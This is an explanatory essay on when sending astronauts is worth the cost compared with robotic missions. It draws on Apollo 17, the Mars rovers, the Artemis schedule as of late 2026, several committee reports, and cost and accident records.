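# Crewed versus Robotic Spaceflight: What the Debate Shows About When Human Presence Is Worth Its Cost

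## Crewed and robotic spaceflight: what the dispute is about

A crewed space mission carries people, while a robotic one has nobody aboard and people on Earth direct it by radio. The Soviet Union and the United States flew both kinds from the early 1960s, and scientists, engineers and politicians have argued ever since about how to divide money and effort between the two.

*Human spaceflight*, a pair of short essays published in the magazine Physics World in 2009, presents both sides of the dispute. David Clements argued that a space agency must always put the crew's survival first, so it cuts science when a crewed programme runs short, and that robots return more knowledge for the same money. Ian Crawford argued that astronauts can make judgements in the field faster than robots, and that some research, such as the study of bone loss in weightlessness, needs human subjects. Clements thought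 governments fly people mainly for prestige, and Crawford agreed that science would never be the only motive.

The dispute involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is which method yields more knowledge for the money, and the second is whether anything besides knowledge justifies sending a crew. *The Future of Human Spaceflight* (Mindell, Uebelhart and colleagues, 2009) offers a rule that covers both. Under this rule, an aim justifies sending people only if it requires them to be there, is worth more than whatever else the money could have bought, and is worth risking lives.

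### Apollo 17 and Opportunity

In December 1972 NASA, the US space agency, sent three astronauts to the Moon on Apollo 17. Ronald Evans stayed in lunar orbit while Eugene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt, a geologist, landed and lived for three days in a small lander. Each day they put on spacesuits and worked outside for about seven hours, which astronauts call a spacewalk even on the Moon's surface. They drove an electric car, collected rock, drilled into the soil and set up instruments.

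On the second outing Schmitt noticed a patch of orange soil at the edge of a crater. Nobody had planned for it. He dug a trench, and the two men took samples and a core. They had only about half an hour there, because they had to leave while they still had enough oxygen to walk back to the lander if the car broke down. Controllers in Houston tracked that limit, while a room of scientists watched the television pictures and sent up requests.

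The rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 with cameras, a rock grinder and instruments for identifying minerals. On a typical day, it sent pictures and measurements to Earth, usually through a spacecraft orbiting Mars. Scientists studied them and argued over what to examine next. Engineers turned the choice into a list of commands, tested it in simulation and transmitted it for the next Martian morning. The rover then carried out the commands on its own, and the team learned the results when the next data arrived. NASA had planned for the mission to last ninety days, but Opportunity kept working until 2018.

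Both missions needed scientists to choose targets and engineers to monitor the machines. They differed in where the geologist was and how long it took to respond to something unexpected. In *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency*, Crawford (2012) points out that the Apollo 17 astronauts covered 35.7 km in three days, whereas Opportunity needed eight years to cover 34.4 km.

### Distance and delay

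Part of that gap comes from the light delay, the time a radio signal takes to reach a spacecraft. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, so the delay is the distance divided by that speed. Anyone who sends a command has to wait twice the delay to see the result, because the command has to go out and the picture has to come back.

Low Earth orbit, where space stations fly, is a few hundred kilometres up. NASA plans to park a test version of a Moon lander there in 2027, at a height of 273 miles (439 km), according to EconoTimes' *NASA Plans 2027 Orion Docking Tests Ahead of Planned 2028 Moon Landing* (2026). When the crew of Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026, they got as far as 252,756 miles (about 407,000 km) from Earth, according to NASA. The distance to Mars varies because it and Earth circle the Sun at different speeds.

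| Place | Distance from Earth | Signal one way | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, directly overhead | 439 km | 0.0015 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| Just beyond the Moon | 407,000 km | 1.4 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest | about 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | about 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |

Controllers usually communicate with spacecraft in low orbit through relay satellites much higher up. This adds about a quarter of a second each way, which is still short enough for ordinary conversation. At the Moon the delay is noticeable but manageable. When Cernan and Schmitt took off, a controller in Houston was operating the television camera on the rover they had left behind, and he had to send the command to tilt it upwards a few seconds early.

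Steering of that kind doesn't work on Mars. Opportunity's top speed was about 5 cm a second. If a driver in California had seen a rock ahead in its live pictures when Mars was at its nearest, the picture would already have been three minutes old, and the order to stop would have taken another three minutes to arrive. The rover would have rolled 18 metres in the meantime. With Mars at its farthest, it would have rolled more than 130 metres. A driver could move the rover a little at a time and wait for a new picture after each move, but each step would take between six and forty-four minutes and would be possible only while the rover had sunlight and a radio link, so sending a day's instructions at once wastes less time.

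Crawford also holds that real-time control from Earth cannot work effectively beyond the Moon. The Soviet Union used this method on the Moon in 1973, when a team on Earth drove the rover Lunokhod 2 about 39 km in less than five months. Opportunity took more than ten years to go that far. This somewhat weakens the comparison with Apollo 17, because Opportunity was slow not only for lack of a crew. Mars is also far away, the rover's solar panels gave it little power, and its drivers had to avoid mistakes that no one could go and fix.

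### Presence, involvement, teleoperation, autonomy

Everyday talk of "humans versus robots" mixes together several things that vary separately. Human presence means people are physically where the work is done. Human involvement means people take part in the work, whether on site or from a distance. Teleoperation means steering a machine from a distance in real time or nearly so, as the Lunokhod drivers did. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its next actions without waiting for instructions.

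The Mars rover Opportunity relied heavily on people, though none were present. Its drivers did not teleoperate it in the strict sense, because it had modest autonomy and could use its cameras to detect obstacles and steer around them. Later rovers have more autonomy, and AI has begun to plan some of their drives. Crewed missions also combine human and robotic work, in different proportions. Apollo 17, for example, had astronauts on the surface and a teleoperated camera on their lunar rover.

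Some cases fall between the two camps. The Hubble Space Telescope is a robotic observatory, but astronauts visited it five times to repair and upgrade it, and Clements and Crawford each claimed it as evidence for his own side. A crew orbiting Mars could steer rovers on the surface with hardly any delay, which would keep quick human judgement without landing people. The need for people to stay involved in exploration therefore doesn't by itself justify putting them aboard.

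### From Apollo to Artemis

The Soviet Union put the first person into orbit in April 1961. The following month, Alan Shepard made the first American spaceflight, a short trip into space and back, and John Glenn orbited Earth in 1962. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Five more crews landed there, ending with Apollo 17. Over roughly the same years, the Soviet Union used three robotic craft to bring back small amounts of lunar soil and drove two Lunokhod rovers on the Moon.

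After Apollo, crews stayed in low Earth orbit for more than half a century, while robotic probes visited every other planet. Byerly, in *Issues and Opportunities Regarding the U S Space Program*, dates the lack of consensus about the future of human spaceflight to the end of Apollo.

The Space Shuttle, a partly reusable American spaceplane, flew from 1981 to 2011. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up during its return in February 2003, each with the loss of all seven crew members. The Columbia accident reopened the public argument over the purpose of sending astronauts into space. Byerly records that two American scientific boards held a workshop that November on the purpose of the whole civil space programme. By then the International Space Station, a laboratory that the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built together, was partly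 complete. Its partners launched the first piece in 1998, and crews have lived aboard continuously since November 2000.

Meanwhile, only robots explored Mars. NASA landed a small rover there in 1997, the twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity in January 2004, Curiosity in 2012 and Perseverance in 2021. China sent robots to the Moon, landing its first rover there in 2013 and returning samples in 2020 and 2024.

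This history makes the evidence lopsided. Astronauts have worked on another world six times, all within three and a half years, with the technology of the 1960s. No crew has been to Mars. Comparing astronauts with modern rovers therefore means either comparing work done on different worlds in different decades or testing them side by side on Earth.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The gap in crewed exploration is closing, but more slowly than NASA once planned. Artemis I, the first flight of the American programme to return astronauts to the Moon, sent an empty Orion capsule around the Moon in November 2022. In April 2026 Artemis II carried Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover and Christina Koch of NASA and the Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen around the Moon, without landing, on a voyage of nearly ten days. They were the first people to leave low Earth orbit in over fifty years, as Universe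 Today's *Artemis III* notes, and they went farther from Earth than anyone before them.

Artemis III was supposed to make the landing, but in February 2026 NASA turned it into a 2027 test in low Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028 (NASA, 2026). NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, explained that each flight should be a big enough step to make progress without taking needless risk, as in the Apollo years. Under the old plan, according to EconoTimes, a crew would have gone to the surface without first having a chance to rehearse with a lander in space. Universe Today attributes the change to delays at SpaceX and Blue Origin, the two companies building landers, which made the old timetable unworkable. This is compatible with Kshatriya's explanation.

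The new Artemis III is a rehearsal of about fourteen days. Four astronauts in an Orion capsule are to dock with a test version of Blue Origin's lander and spend about two days trying out its cabin, controls and life support. They are then to dock for up to two hours with a SpaceX vehicle, without going aboard. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported in October that officials considered a mid-2027 launch on track. On Artemis IV, two astronauts would land on the Moon while two stayed in Orion. NASA has not yet chosen whose lander they will use, and both companies must first complete an uncrewed demonstration.

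The 2028 date is also presidential policy. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14369, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025), calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and, by 2030, for the first elements of a permanent outpost there and a commercial replacement for the Space Station. Rivalry with China drives much of the hurry. *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) is the prepared text of a speech in which Isaacman spoke of "a new space race" and said China would soon have what it needs to land astronauts within three years.

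Several problems could delay the landing. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded in 2026, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026) reported in June that NASA wanted another rocket for the first of the company's landers. The October plan for Artemis III still has New Glenn launching Blue Origin's test vehicle. NASA's inspector general concluded in the spring that the new lunar spacesuit might not be ready until 2031. According to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*, the suit's maker, Axiom, remained confident of a 2028 landing. In November, Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026) described a two-seal connection for the Moon rocket's fuel lines, meant to stop the leaks that delayed the first two Artemis flights. A 2028 landing is possible, but the schedule leaves little room for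 further problems.

Less attention has gone to what the astronauts will do once they arrive. Casey Dreier, who leads space policy at The Planetary Society, an American advocacy group, wrote in June in *The consensus problem* that after fifteen years and more than $100 billion, the programme's work on the lunar surface "remains unclear". NASA says it will concentrate on scientific questions that people on site can answer best, which assumes that there are enough such questions to justify sending a crew. The best way to check that assumption is to look at what crews added to past missions and how much their presence cost.

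## Arguments and committee reports: what would justify sending people

Whether crews have been worth their cost depends on their purpose, since an astronaut may be poor value for geology but good value for diplomacy. In 2009, Mindell and colleagues proposed a rule for sorting the possible purposes. They called an aim primary if it requires people and is worth both the opportunity cost (what else the money could have bought) and the risk to life. An aim is secondary if a crew would help with it but it cannot justify the cost or the danger by itself. They counted exploration, national pride and international prestige as primary, and science, economic development, jobs, technology and education as secondary.

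They assumed that the United States would go on flying people, and left the question of whether it should for another paper. A government that uses the test their way can decide which aims to put first in a programme it already has. A stricter judge could argue that no aim meets the same three conditions.

### Why science came second

Mindell and colleagues wrote that a person walking on another planet may still be better than a rover at spotting important rocks, and that a crew on Mars might make revolutionary discoveries. But they objected to the price. A Mars landing would cost many times the total budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, and few people argue that field geology alone is worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

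Medical research on astronauts failed as a justification for a different reason. Learning how to protect people from weightlessness cannot be the reason to send them into space, because nobody needs that knowledge unless people fly. The research might also help patients on Earth. But doctors may not put people in serious danger for an experiment, however useful the result, and Mindell and colleagues thought similar limits would apply to spaceflight purely for health research. Crawford is right that studies of bone loss need human subjects, but that alone does not show that anyone should go.

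The other secondary aims can be met more cheaply in other ways. A government that wants better solar cells can pay for research on solar cells. The Space Shuttle program employed over two thousand civil servants and the equivalent of fifteen thousand full-time contractors, but it was a very expensive way to create jobs. No known resource in space could yet be mined at a profit, and if one ever could, remote machines would extract it for less than a crew.

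The argument about science is the weakest of these. The National Science Foundation's budget gives a sense of what else the money could buy, but Mindell and colleagues put no value on what a crew might find, and "few argue" only reports an opinion. Someone who thought the discovery of life on Mars was worth $300 billion could accept the whole test and still call science primary. Much also depends on whether science has to justify the whole cost of the crewed programme or only the extra cost of doing research on flights that will happen anyway. Its value may fall far short of the whole cost but easily exceed the extra cost. A scientist who opposes crewed flight and one who wants experiments aboard the next mission could therefore hold the same view of sending astronauts.

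Mindell and colleagues treated prestige more gently. They wrote that the benefits to a country of being represented in space have generally justified the cost and the deaths, much as they do for military service. That inference rests on the fact that governments have paid, and it doesn't show that the same money spent another way would have bought less prestige, which is the comparison they required for technology and education.

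### Does exploration need explorers?

Exploration is the main justification for sending people in this scheme. Mindell and colleagues defined it as "an expansion of the realm of human experience", by which they meant taking people to new places and situations, and so changing what it means to be human. They concluded that exploration in this sense is possible only if people go. Curiosity didn't qualify, because robots can find out what is out there at a fraction of the cost and risk. They also rejected the popular idea that people have an inborn urge to explore, for which they saw no historical, social or genetic evidence. Even if such an urge existed, they argued, it would give no government a reason to act now, since people would reach the stars sooner or later anyway.

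That is true, but it follows from the definition. Someone who defines exploration as finding out what lies over the horizon can just as easily conclude that a good camera is enough, and neither person has learned anything about spaceflight.

The best reply is that some goals require a person to be there. Landing a drone on the summit of Everest would not satisfy someone who wants to climb it. If enough people want humans to stand on Mars, as well as to learn what it is like, robots cannot fully satisfy them either. Mindell and colleagues offered Apollo as evidence that people do want this. They wrote that the sight of human beings walking somewhere other than Earth impressed the world more than any technology or scientific result.

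This reply satisfies the first part of the test but leaves the other two open. It shows that the wish makes sense, and perhaps that many people share it, but the wish could still be worth less than hundreds of billions of dollars or several lives. The wish may also be fading. Mindell and colleagues noted that young Americans were used to remote and virtual presence, were keen on the Mars rovers, and might not accept older arguments about the importance of being there. Besides, only twelve people have walked on the Moon, and everyone else has seen its surface in pictures, as they see the surface of Mars.

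### The 2014 review

In 2010 Congress ordered a study of the goals and direction of American human spaceflight, which led to the National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014). To find reasons for sending people, the council's committee read earlier reports, heard speakers, collected almost 200 essays and sifted 1,604 suggestions from Twitter. It found no new reasons, and divided the existing ones into five it called pragmatic and two it called aspirational.

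| Reason | What the committee concluded | Does it require people in space? |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and technology (pragmatic) | Crewed flight has brought benefits, but nobody can compare them reliably with those of other research spending | No |
| National security (pragmatic) | Satellites do the work, and crews contribute little directly | No |
| National stature and international relations (pragmatic) | Leadership brings pride and standing, and cooperation has political benefits | No; other spending can serve the same goal |
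| Education and inspiration (pragmatic) | Astronauts inspire some students, but so do other things, and the effect is hard to measure | No |
| Science (pragmatic) | People improvise better, while robots go farther, sooner and for much less | It depends on the question |
| Survival of the species (aspirational) | Nobody knows whether a settlement could outlive humanity on Earth | Yes |
| Shared destiny and the wish to explore (aspirational) | An important reason for those who feel it, and unconvincing to those who don't | Yes |

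The table shows why no single reason was enough. The reasons with practical benefits did not depend on sending people, and the others had problems of their own. Survival is a very distant aim, and the committee thought that limiting a disaster's effects was far more feasible than moving a self-sustaining population off Earth, except for events that would wipe out everyone on the planet. Destiny persuades only people who already believe in it. The committee suspected that advocates usually cite several reasons because nobody finds any one of them convincing alone.

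The economic argument for spaceflight was made with little knowledge of how large the benefits were. In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute estimated that every dollar NASA spent returned seven. But the institute assumed that NASA's research paid off at about the same rate as federal research in general, so the estimate could not show whether spaceflight was a better investment than anything else. A 1976 study by the firm Mathematica compared the development of four technologies with what would have happened without NASA. It estimated a gain of $7 billion, mostly from getting the technologies to market sooner, with integrated circuits accounting for $5 billion. Even this more careful method doesn't show what a government should expect today, because NASA's share of federal research and development spending fell from nearly 30 percent in 1967 to about 4.5 percent in 2009. The older studies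 also mostly combined crewed and robotic flight.

Committees can work out by reasoning alone which aims need a person at all. The 2009 and 2014 groups did so without new measurements, and they agreed about technology, education and most of science. They could not determine how large the benefits are, and they disagreed about prestige. Mindell and colleagues placed it among the aims that only people can achieve, while the 2014 committee placed it among those that other spending can also serve. Further reasoning won't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how governments and publics have responded to crews and to robots, which has to be checked in the political record.

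The committee also drew up two "enduring questions" to guide the programme: how far from Earth humans can go, and what humans can discover and achieve when "we" get there. It explained that "we" meant people, not their robots. Like the 2009 definition of exploration, these questions require a crew by definition.

The National Research Council committee still presented it as its judgement that the aspirational reasons and the practical benefits together argued for continuing the American programme. Reasons that each fall short can be enough when combined, but the committee had no amounts to add up. It had found most of the benefits difficult to quantify, and it warned that no defensible calculation of the tangible ones was ever likely to show a positive economic return.

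The committee also attached conditions to its support. NASA should commit to one distant goal, a landing on Mars, and work towards it in steps that each lead to the next. It should not begin a route that the five-year budget could not support on schedule, and if money ran short later, it should switch to something less ambitious. The committee added that no programme beyond low Earth orbit could meet its principles on a budget that rose only with inflation, so it was supporting a programme that the United States was not then funding.

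### The case against crews

Some of the best-known critics of sending people into space have been physicists and astronomers. James Van Allen, who discovered Earth's radiation belts, asked in a 2004 essay whether human spaceflight had become obsolete. He concluded that the only motive left for it was an ideology of adventure, which almost everyone enjoys second-hand. That year the physicist Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate, objected to President George W. Bush's plan to send astronauts back to the Moon and on to Mars. He feared it would take money from the telescopes and robotic probes that did the important science.

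Donald Goldsmith, an American astronomer and writer, and Martin Rees, a British cosmologist, gave a fuller version in Scientific American's *Do We Really Need to Send Humans into Space?* (2020). They argue mainly that any advantage a geologist on the spot still has is temporary, because engineers improve spacecraft every year while human bodies stay much the same from one generation to the next. Spacecraft also need only power, whereas people need oxygen, water, food and shelter.

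In another essay, Rees and Goldsmith went further and wrote that robots can already outperform astronauts as explorers. They conceded that fifty years ago nobody would have claimed that a machine could have found Apollo 17's orange soil. But they cited a Mars rover that steers around obstacles on its own, the first helicopter flight in another planet's atmosphere, and probes that have visited every planet. This evidence doesn't fully support their claim. The probes show that robots can go where crews can't, and steering around a boulder is a different skill from noticing an odd patch of soil and deciding to dig there. Showing that machines explore better would require comparing them with people on the same ground, as some field trials have tried to do.

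The 2020 essay is stronger where it considers the motives for crewed flight one at a time. Goldsmith and Rees thought machines would do any mining of the Moon or the asteroids, if it ever became profitable. They argued that colonists fleeing a damaged Earth would take along the habits that damaged it and leave some eight billion people behind. National rivalry, in their view, gives exploration no lasting basis, and carrying it into space makes conflict more likely both there and on Earth. They took the uplift of the human spirit more seriously. The Shuttle flights that repaired the Hubble telescope cost more than a newer and better replacement would have, they wrote, yet the repairs raised people's spirits, and abandoning the telescope would have been a blow. This is a significant concession from opponents of crewed flight, but they asked whether the benefit is so much greater than the pleasure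 people take in robots that it justifies the expense and danger. The rover Opportunity also won wide affection, at almost certainly less than 1 percent of the cost of a comparable human expedition.

Goldsmith and Rees also limited their claim to public policy over the next few decades. They expected people to travel to other worlds eventually if civilisation became stable enough. They saw little hope of stopping wealthy individuals who want to go to Mars, because such people answer only to themselves.

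Goldsmith and Rees also objected that a crew could prevent scientists from answering the most important question it was sent to study, because people leave traces of Earth life wherever they land. If explorers later found Earth-like microbes on Mars, biologists might be unable to tell whether life had crossed between the planets billions of years ago or had arrived with a recent landing. Robots can contaminate a planet too, but Goldsmith and Rees argued that the problem would be much worse with human colonies, even small ones that only do research.

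David Clements argued from opportunity cost in his exchange with Ian Crawford. By 2009 the rovers Spirit and Opportunity had cost just under $1 billion together. Clements calculated that for the price of a human mission to Mars, NASA could send about 600 such rovers and carry out something close to a geological survey of the whole planet. This implies a price of around $300 billion for the crewed mission. He left out economies of scale and better rovers, either of which would strengthen his case. But rovers of that design could only examine the surface, and some of the evidence scientists most want lies a hundred metres or more underground.

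### Deep drilling and the commission of 2005

In December 2004 the Royal Astronomical Society, a British learned society for astronomy and geophysics, asked three scientists whether sending people into space would advance those subjects in ways that were otherwise impossible or less certain. They were Frank Close, a particle physicist; John Dudeney, deputy director of the British Antarctic Survey; and Ken Pounds, an X-ray astronomer. None had taken a position on the question, and they described themselves as initially inclined to scepticism. Their 2005 *Report of the Commission on the Scientific Case for Human Space Exploration* concluded that three scientific aims needed people.

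On the Moon, they wanted rock cores from as deep as 100 metres at many different sites. Particles from the Sun and debris from impacts have been collecting there for some four billion years, with no air or weather to erase them, so the cores would hold a history of the Sun and the early solar system. On Mars, they wanted to drill through the permafrost, because any surviving life has probably retreated to depths where water is still liquid. If Mars turned out to be lifeless, they wanted to learn what that meant for Earth's future, which they thought would require exploring all of Mars in detail.

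Their case for a crew rests on what robotics specialists told them. Engineers can usually automate one well-defined task at one well-defined place. As the task gets more complicated, the time a machine can run before it needs a person falls sharply. One of the specialists, R. Daniel of Oxford University, thought a machine could bring up a three-kilometre ice core in Antarctica unaided, though the operators might need 27 attempts and some equipment would break. But people would have to be there to change strategy in response to what they were finding, or to drill another hole nearby. His colleague P. Newman remarked that tightening a nut is trivial for a person but hard for a machine.

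The commission also considered surveying from the surface. To visit every 100-metre square in an area 10 km by 10 km during one lunar daytime, about two weeks, a rover would have to travel at roughly 1 metre a second, twenty times Opportunity's top speed. Drivers on Earth might manage that speed on the near side of the Moon, with software to predict what lay just ahead. On Mars, the commission thought, rovers without people nearby would move slowly along narrow tracks.

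This argument is more precise than the usual praise of human versatility because it specifies the jobs and what would go wrong, but it is still a forecast based on interviews. The commission called it "self-evident" that people explore better than machines, and illustrated this with the biologist Charles Cockell's story of going into a shop for paper clips and also coming out with a Monopoly set for his sister. The story is a good example of noticing something unplanned, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens on a planet or how much it is worth. The forecast covered twenty to thirty years, so it can now start to be checked. The part about judgement looks more likely to prove wrong, since AI already plans some of the drives on Mars. Better planning does not help much with broken drills and stuck nuts, which need hands.

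Close and colleagues guessed that an activity in space might cost ten times as much with people present. A full British share in an international programme would cost about £150 million a year, roughly 5 percent of the budget of the country's research councils, and they thought it undesirable to take that money from science. Prestige, industry and education would have to help justify it. Yet they had also written that public funding must rest on scientific aims that only people could achieve. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless science has to justify only part of the cost. Their position is similar to that of Mindell's group, who also held that science alone could not justify the cost, although Close and colleagues thought far more highly of what a crew would discover.

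They applied the same reasoning to telescopes. The far side of the Moon would be an excellent place for radio astronomy, but building there costs so much that they doubted astronomers would choose it unless people were already on the Moon for other reasons.

### The Mars strategy of 2025

The newest statement of what scientists would do with a crew is the National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026), which a committee working for NASA released in December 2025. It ranks eleven objectives by priority, four of which are about Mars itself: signs of past or present life (first), the history of its water and carbon dioxide (second), its geological record (third) and the causes of its great dust storms (fifth).

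The other seven are mainly about how people, other organisms and equipment from Earth would fare on Mars. The committee wants to track the crew's health, minds and teamwork (fourth) and find local materials that could supply water and propellant (sixth). It would study whether a plant species and an animal species can reproduce normally over several generations (seventh), and whether the microbes in the living quarters stay stable and harmless (eighth). It would also study the effects of Martian dust on bodies and machines (ninth), how plants, animals and microbes live together as an ecosystem (tenth), and radiation in the habitat and at the sampling sites (eleventh). By the 2009 reasoning, most of these seven matter only if people are going to live on Mars for some other reason. They are a good plan for a crew, but most do little to justify sending one.

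The committee then designed four campaigns of three landings each. In the three highest-ranked, a crew stays for 30 Martian days, an uncrewed ship brings cargo, and a later crew stays for 300. The top-ranked campaign uses one site with glacier ice near the surface and varied rocks, explores 100 km or more around it, and addresses all eleven objectives to some degree. The second concentrates on measurements that serve many objectives, which leaves more freedom in choosing a site. The third drills two to five kilometres down to look for liquid water and anything living in it, and does not study dust storms. The last sends three crews to widely separated places for 30 days each. They would see more of the planet's variety, but their stays would be too short for experiments that follow animals over generations.

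The clearest account of what the National Academies committee expected a crew to add is a passage on "discovery-driven science". It describes a decision tree in which the result of each measurement determines what to do next, including whether to abandon a line of inquiry. A rover team can also follow such a tree, but usually with only one exchange with Earth a day. Astronauts could follow it on the spot, form new hypotheses as they went and cover more ground. The committee cited Apollo in support but offered no new comparison.

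The committee's task assumed that astronauts would go to Mars, so its report could not have shown that they are needed there. The committee also assumed that engineers would solve landing, life support, crew health and the production of fuel for the return. It asked which science people should do on Mars, but did not ask whether a robotic programme at the same price would do more. Its advice therefore concerns only the added cost of doing science on a mission already justified on other grounds.

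Two of its recommendations still bear on the older dispute. The committee wants a laboratory on Mars, but it also wants every crew to bring samples home, probably tens of kilograms, because laboratories on Earth are far better than any that could operate on Mars in the coming century. People on Mars would then matter most for choosing the samples and making measurements that cannot wait for the journey home.

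The other recommendation concerns contamination. International guidelines forbid robots and people from contaminating the regions of Mars most likely to have living organisms, and the committee admitted that these rules would probably prevent many of the activities it proposed. It said it lacked the expertise and authority to resolve this conundrum, and urged NASA to keep working on the guidelines so that explorers could enter such regions. Goldsmith and Rees had treated the same restriction as a reason to keep people away. Robots might finish the search for life before anyone lands, but the committee was not asked to rank the missions that should come before a crew.

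## Cost and accident records: what a crew adds to the bill

Nearly every argument against sending people into space comes back to cost. Some of that cost comes from physics and some from the way governments run large projects. It is hard to say how much comes from each, because nobody has built the same mission both with and without a crew.

### Why people cost more than machines

An astronaut uses nearly 1 kg of oxygen a day, about 3 kg of water for drinking and preparing food, and about 2 kg of packaged food. For four people on a ten-day trip around the Moon, that comes to roughly 240 kg. Four people on a two-and-a-half-year trip to Mars and back would need more than 20 tonnes unless they recycled their air and water. By comparison, Perseverance, the heaviest rover on Mars, weighs about one tonne. The crew would also need a pressurised cabin, radiation protection, and spare parts for everything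 that keeps them alive.

Astronauts also have to come home, which multiplies the mass that must be launched. A rocket's mass before an engine burn, divided by its mass afterwards, is e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the change in speed and u is the exhaust speed. For Apollo's lunar lander, u was about 3.05 km a second. Landing from lunar orbit took a Δv of about 2.1 km a second, so the lander needed about twice as much mass in orbit as it set down on the surface. Returning to orbit took about 1.85 km a second, which multiplied the mass by a further 1.8. Each kilogram that made the round trip therefore required about 3.7 kg in lunar orbit, and roughly 300 kg of rocket and fuel on the launch pad. Each kilogram of a machine that stays on the Moon needs a little over half as much.

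Part of the cost attributed to a crew is the cost of the return trip, and Apollo's spending reflects this. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA spent $118 billion on the Saturn rockets, in 2025 dollars, compared with $47 billion on the capsule and its service module and $28 billion on the lander. Robotic missions that return are expensive too. Crawford cited an estimate of about $6.5 billion for a robotic mission to bring back Martian samples, probably no more than half a kilogram of them, whereas Curiosity, which stayed on Mars, cost $2.5 billion.

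Crew safety adds testing and delay. The uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned in 2022 after what NASA considered a near-perfect flight, but gases trapped in the outer layer of its heat shield had cracked it and broken pieces away. NASA Office of Inspector General's *2025 Report on NASA's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) attributed delays in all the later Artemis missions to the extra heat-shield tests that followed. NASA kept the same design for the crewed flight but chose a gentler path through the atmosphere. If the capsule had been carrying only cargo, NASA might have accepted the damage and flown again.

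NASA also launched 21 robots to the Moon ahead of the Apollo crews over seven years, at a cost of about $12 billion in 2025 dollars (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Some scientists had worried that astronauts would sink into the surface.

A failed robotic mission is easier to accept than a failed crewed one. *The Cost of Perseverance, in Context* (Dreier, 2020) lists Mars Observer among NASA's most expensive Mars missions, at $1.7 billion in 2020 dollars. Controllers lost contact with it in August 1993, days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Nobody died, and NASA could weigh the risk of the next attempt in money alone.

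### The main totals

The table gives the American costs in 2025 dollars.

| Programme | Cost in 2025 dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | $309 billion | 1960–73, including facilities and overheads |
| Space Shuttle | about $290 billion | The whole programme, including flights to the Space Station |
| Space Station | about $150 billion | American spending to 2025, including Shuttle flights |
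| Artemis | about $105 billion | The rocket and capsule from their beginnings, up to the first attempt to launch a crew |
| Curiosity | $3.9 billion | Development, launch and main mission |
| Perseverance | $3.5 billion | Development, launch and main mission |
| Spirit and Opportunity | $1.4 billion | Both rovers, for their planned 90 days |
| Mars Pathfinder | about $0.5 billion | The 1997 lander and its small rover |

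The Apollo figure comes from the Planetary Society's reconstruction of NASA's budgets. The table raises Dreier's 2020-dollar costs for Curiosity, Perseverance, Spirit and Opportunity by about a fifth, because the Society's figure for Apollo's direct costs rose by that much between 2020 and 2025 dollars. Crawford took the Pathfinder cost from internet sources, so it is the least certain of the rover figures. The Shuttle total is based on the $199 billion, in 2010 dollars, given in The Space Review's *Costs of US piloted programs*. The table adjusts the Pathfinder and Shuttle figures using consumer prices.

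The Space Station is the hardest to price. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Extending the Operational Life of the International Space Station Until 2024* (2014) counted $74.4 billion up to fiscal 2013, or about $103 billion in today's money if the whole sum is treated as 2013 dollars. Adding twelve more years at $3 billion to $4.1 billion a year brings the total to about $150 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because NASA spent much of the money in earlier years, when a dollar bought more. Europe, Japan, Canada and Russia paid for their own parts.

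The table takes its Artemis figure of $105 billion, and the period it covers, from The Planetary Society's *Apollo vs. Artemis Spending*. Dreier's 2026 article gives the same figure for a shorter period, from 2017 to the planned landing in 2028. But he reports that NASA has spent about $6 billion a year since 2017, which would total only about $65 billion by 2028 unless spending rose steeply. The table's longer period fits better with the inspector general's 2021 estimate that NASA would have spent $93 billion on Artemis by fiscal 2025. NASA has given no total for its Moon and Mars plans, according to Columbia Gorge News, although Isaacman put the Moon base at about $20 billion over seven years.

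These totals depend on the accounting method. In *Project Apollo 1960*, a spreadsheet of the programme's spending, Dreier puts Apollo's cost at $298 billion in 2024 dollars when he adjusts for space-industry prices, and at $655 billion when he scales it to the same share of today's economy. The first figure measures what the hardware would cost now, and the second how much the country gave up for it.

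Official figures for one project can differ just as much. The Planetary Society's *The Cost of SLS and Orion* counts $23.8 billion for the Artemis rocket, the Space Launch System, up to its first flight in 2022. NASA reports $11.8 billion, which leaves out the earliest design work and the money already spent on later rockets. The rovers' costs have a smaller inconsistency because NASA paid for staff time and buildings from a central account before 2004. The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Exploration Budget Dataset* suggests adding about 10 percent to older missions to correct for this, which would not change any comparison here.

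### How much of the gap is the crew?

A great deal of poor management contributed to the gap between a $3.5 billion rover and a $105 billion Moon programme. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) examined four Artemis systems that NASA had just decided to cancel or repurpose: a more powerful upper stage for the rocket, an adapter to go with it, a second launch tower and a living module for a station in lunar orbit. Their contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. The inspector general projected that the first of the upper stages, which NASA had added to Boeing's contract for $962 million, would have cost $3.7 billion and arrived seven and a half years late. NASA signed the living module's contract with a 2024 launch target, although it had estimated in its own analyses that the chance of meeting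 that date was below 1 percent.

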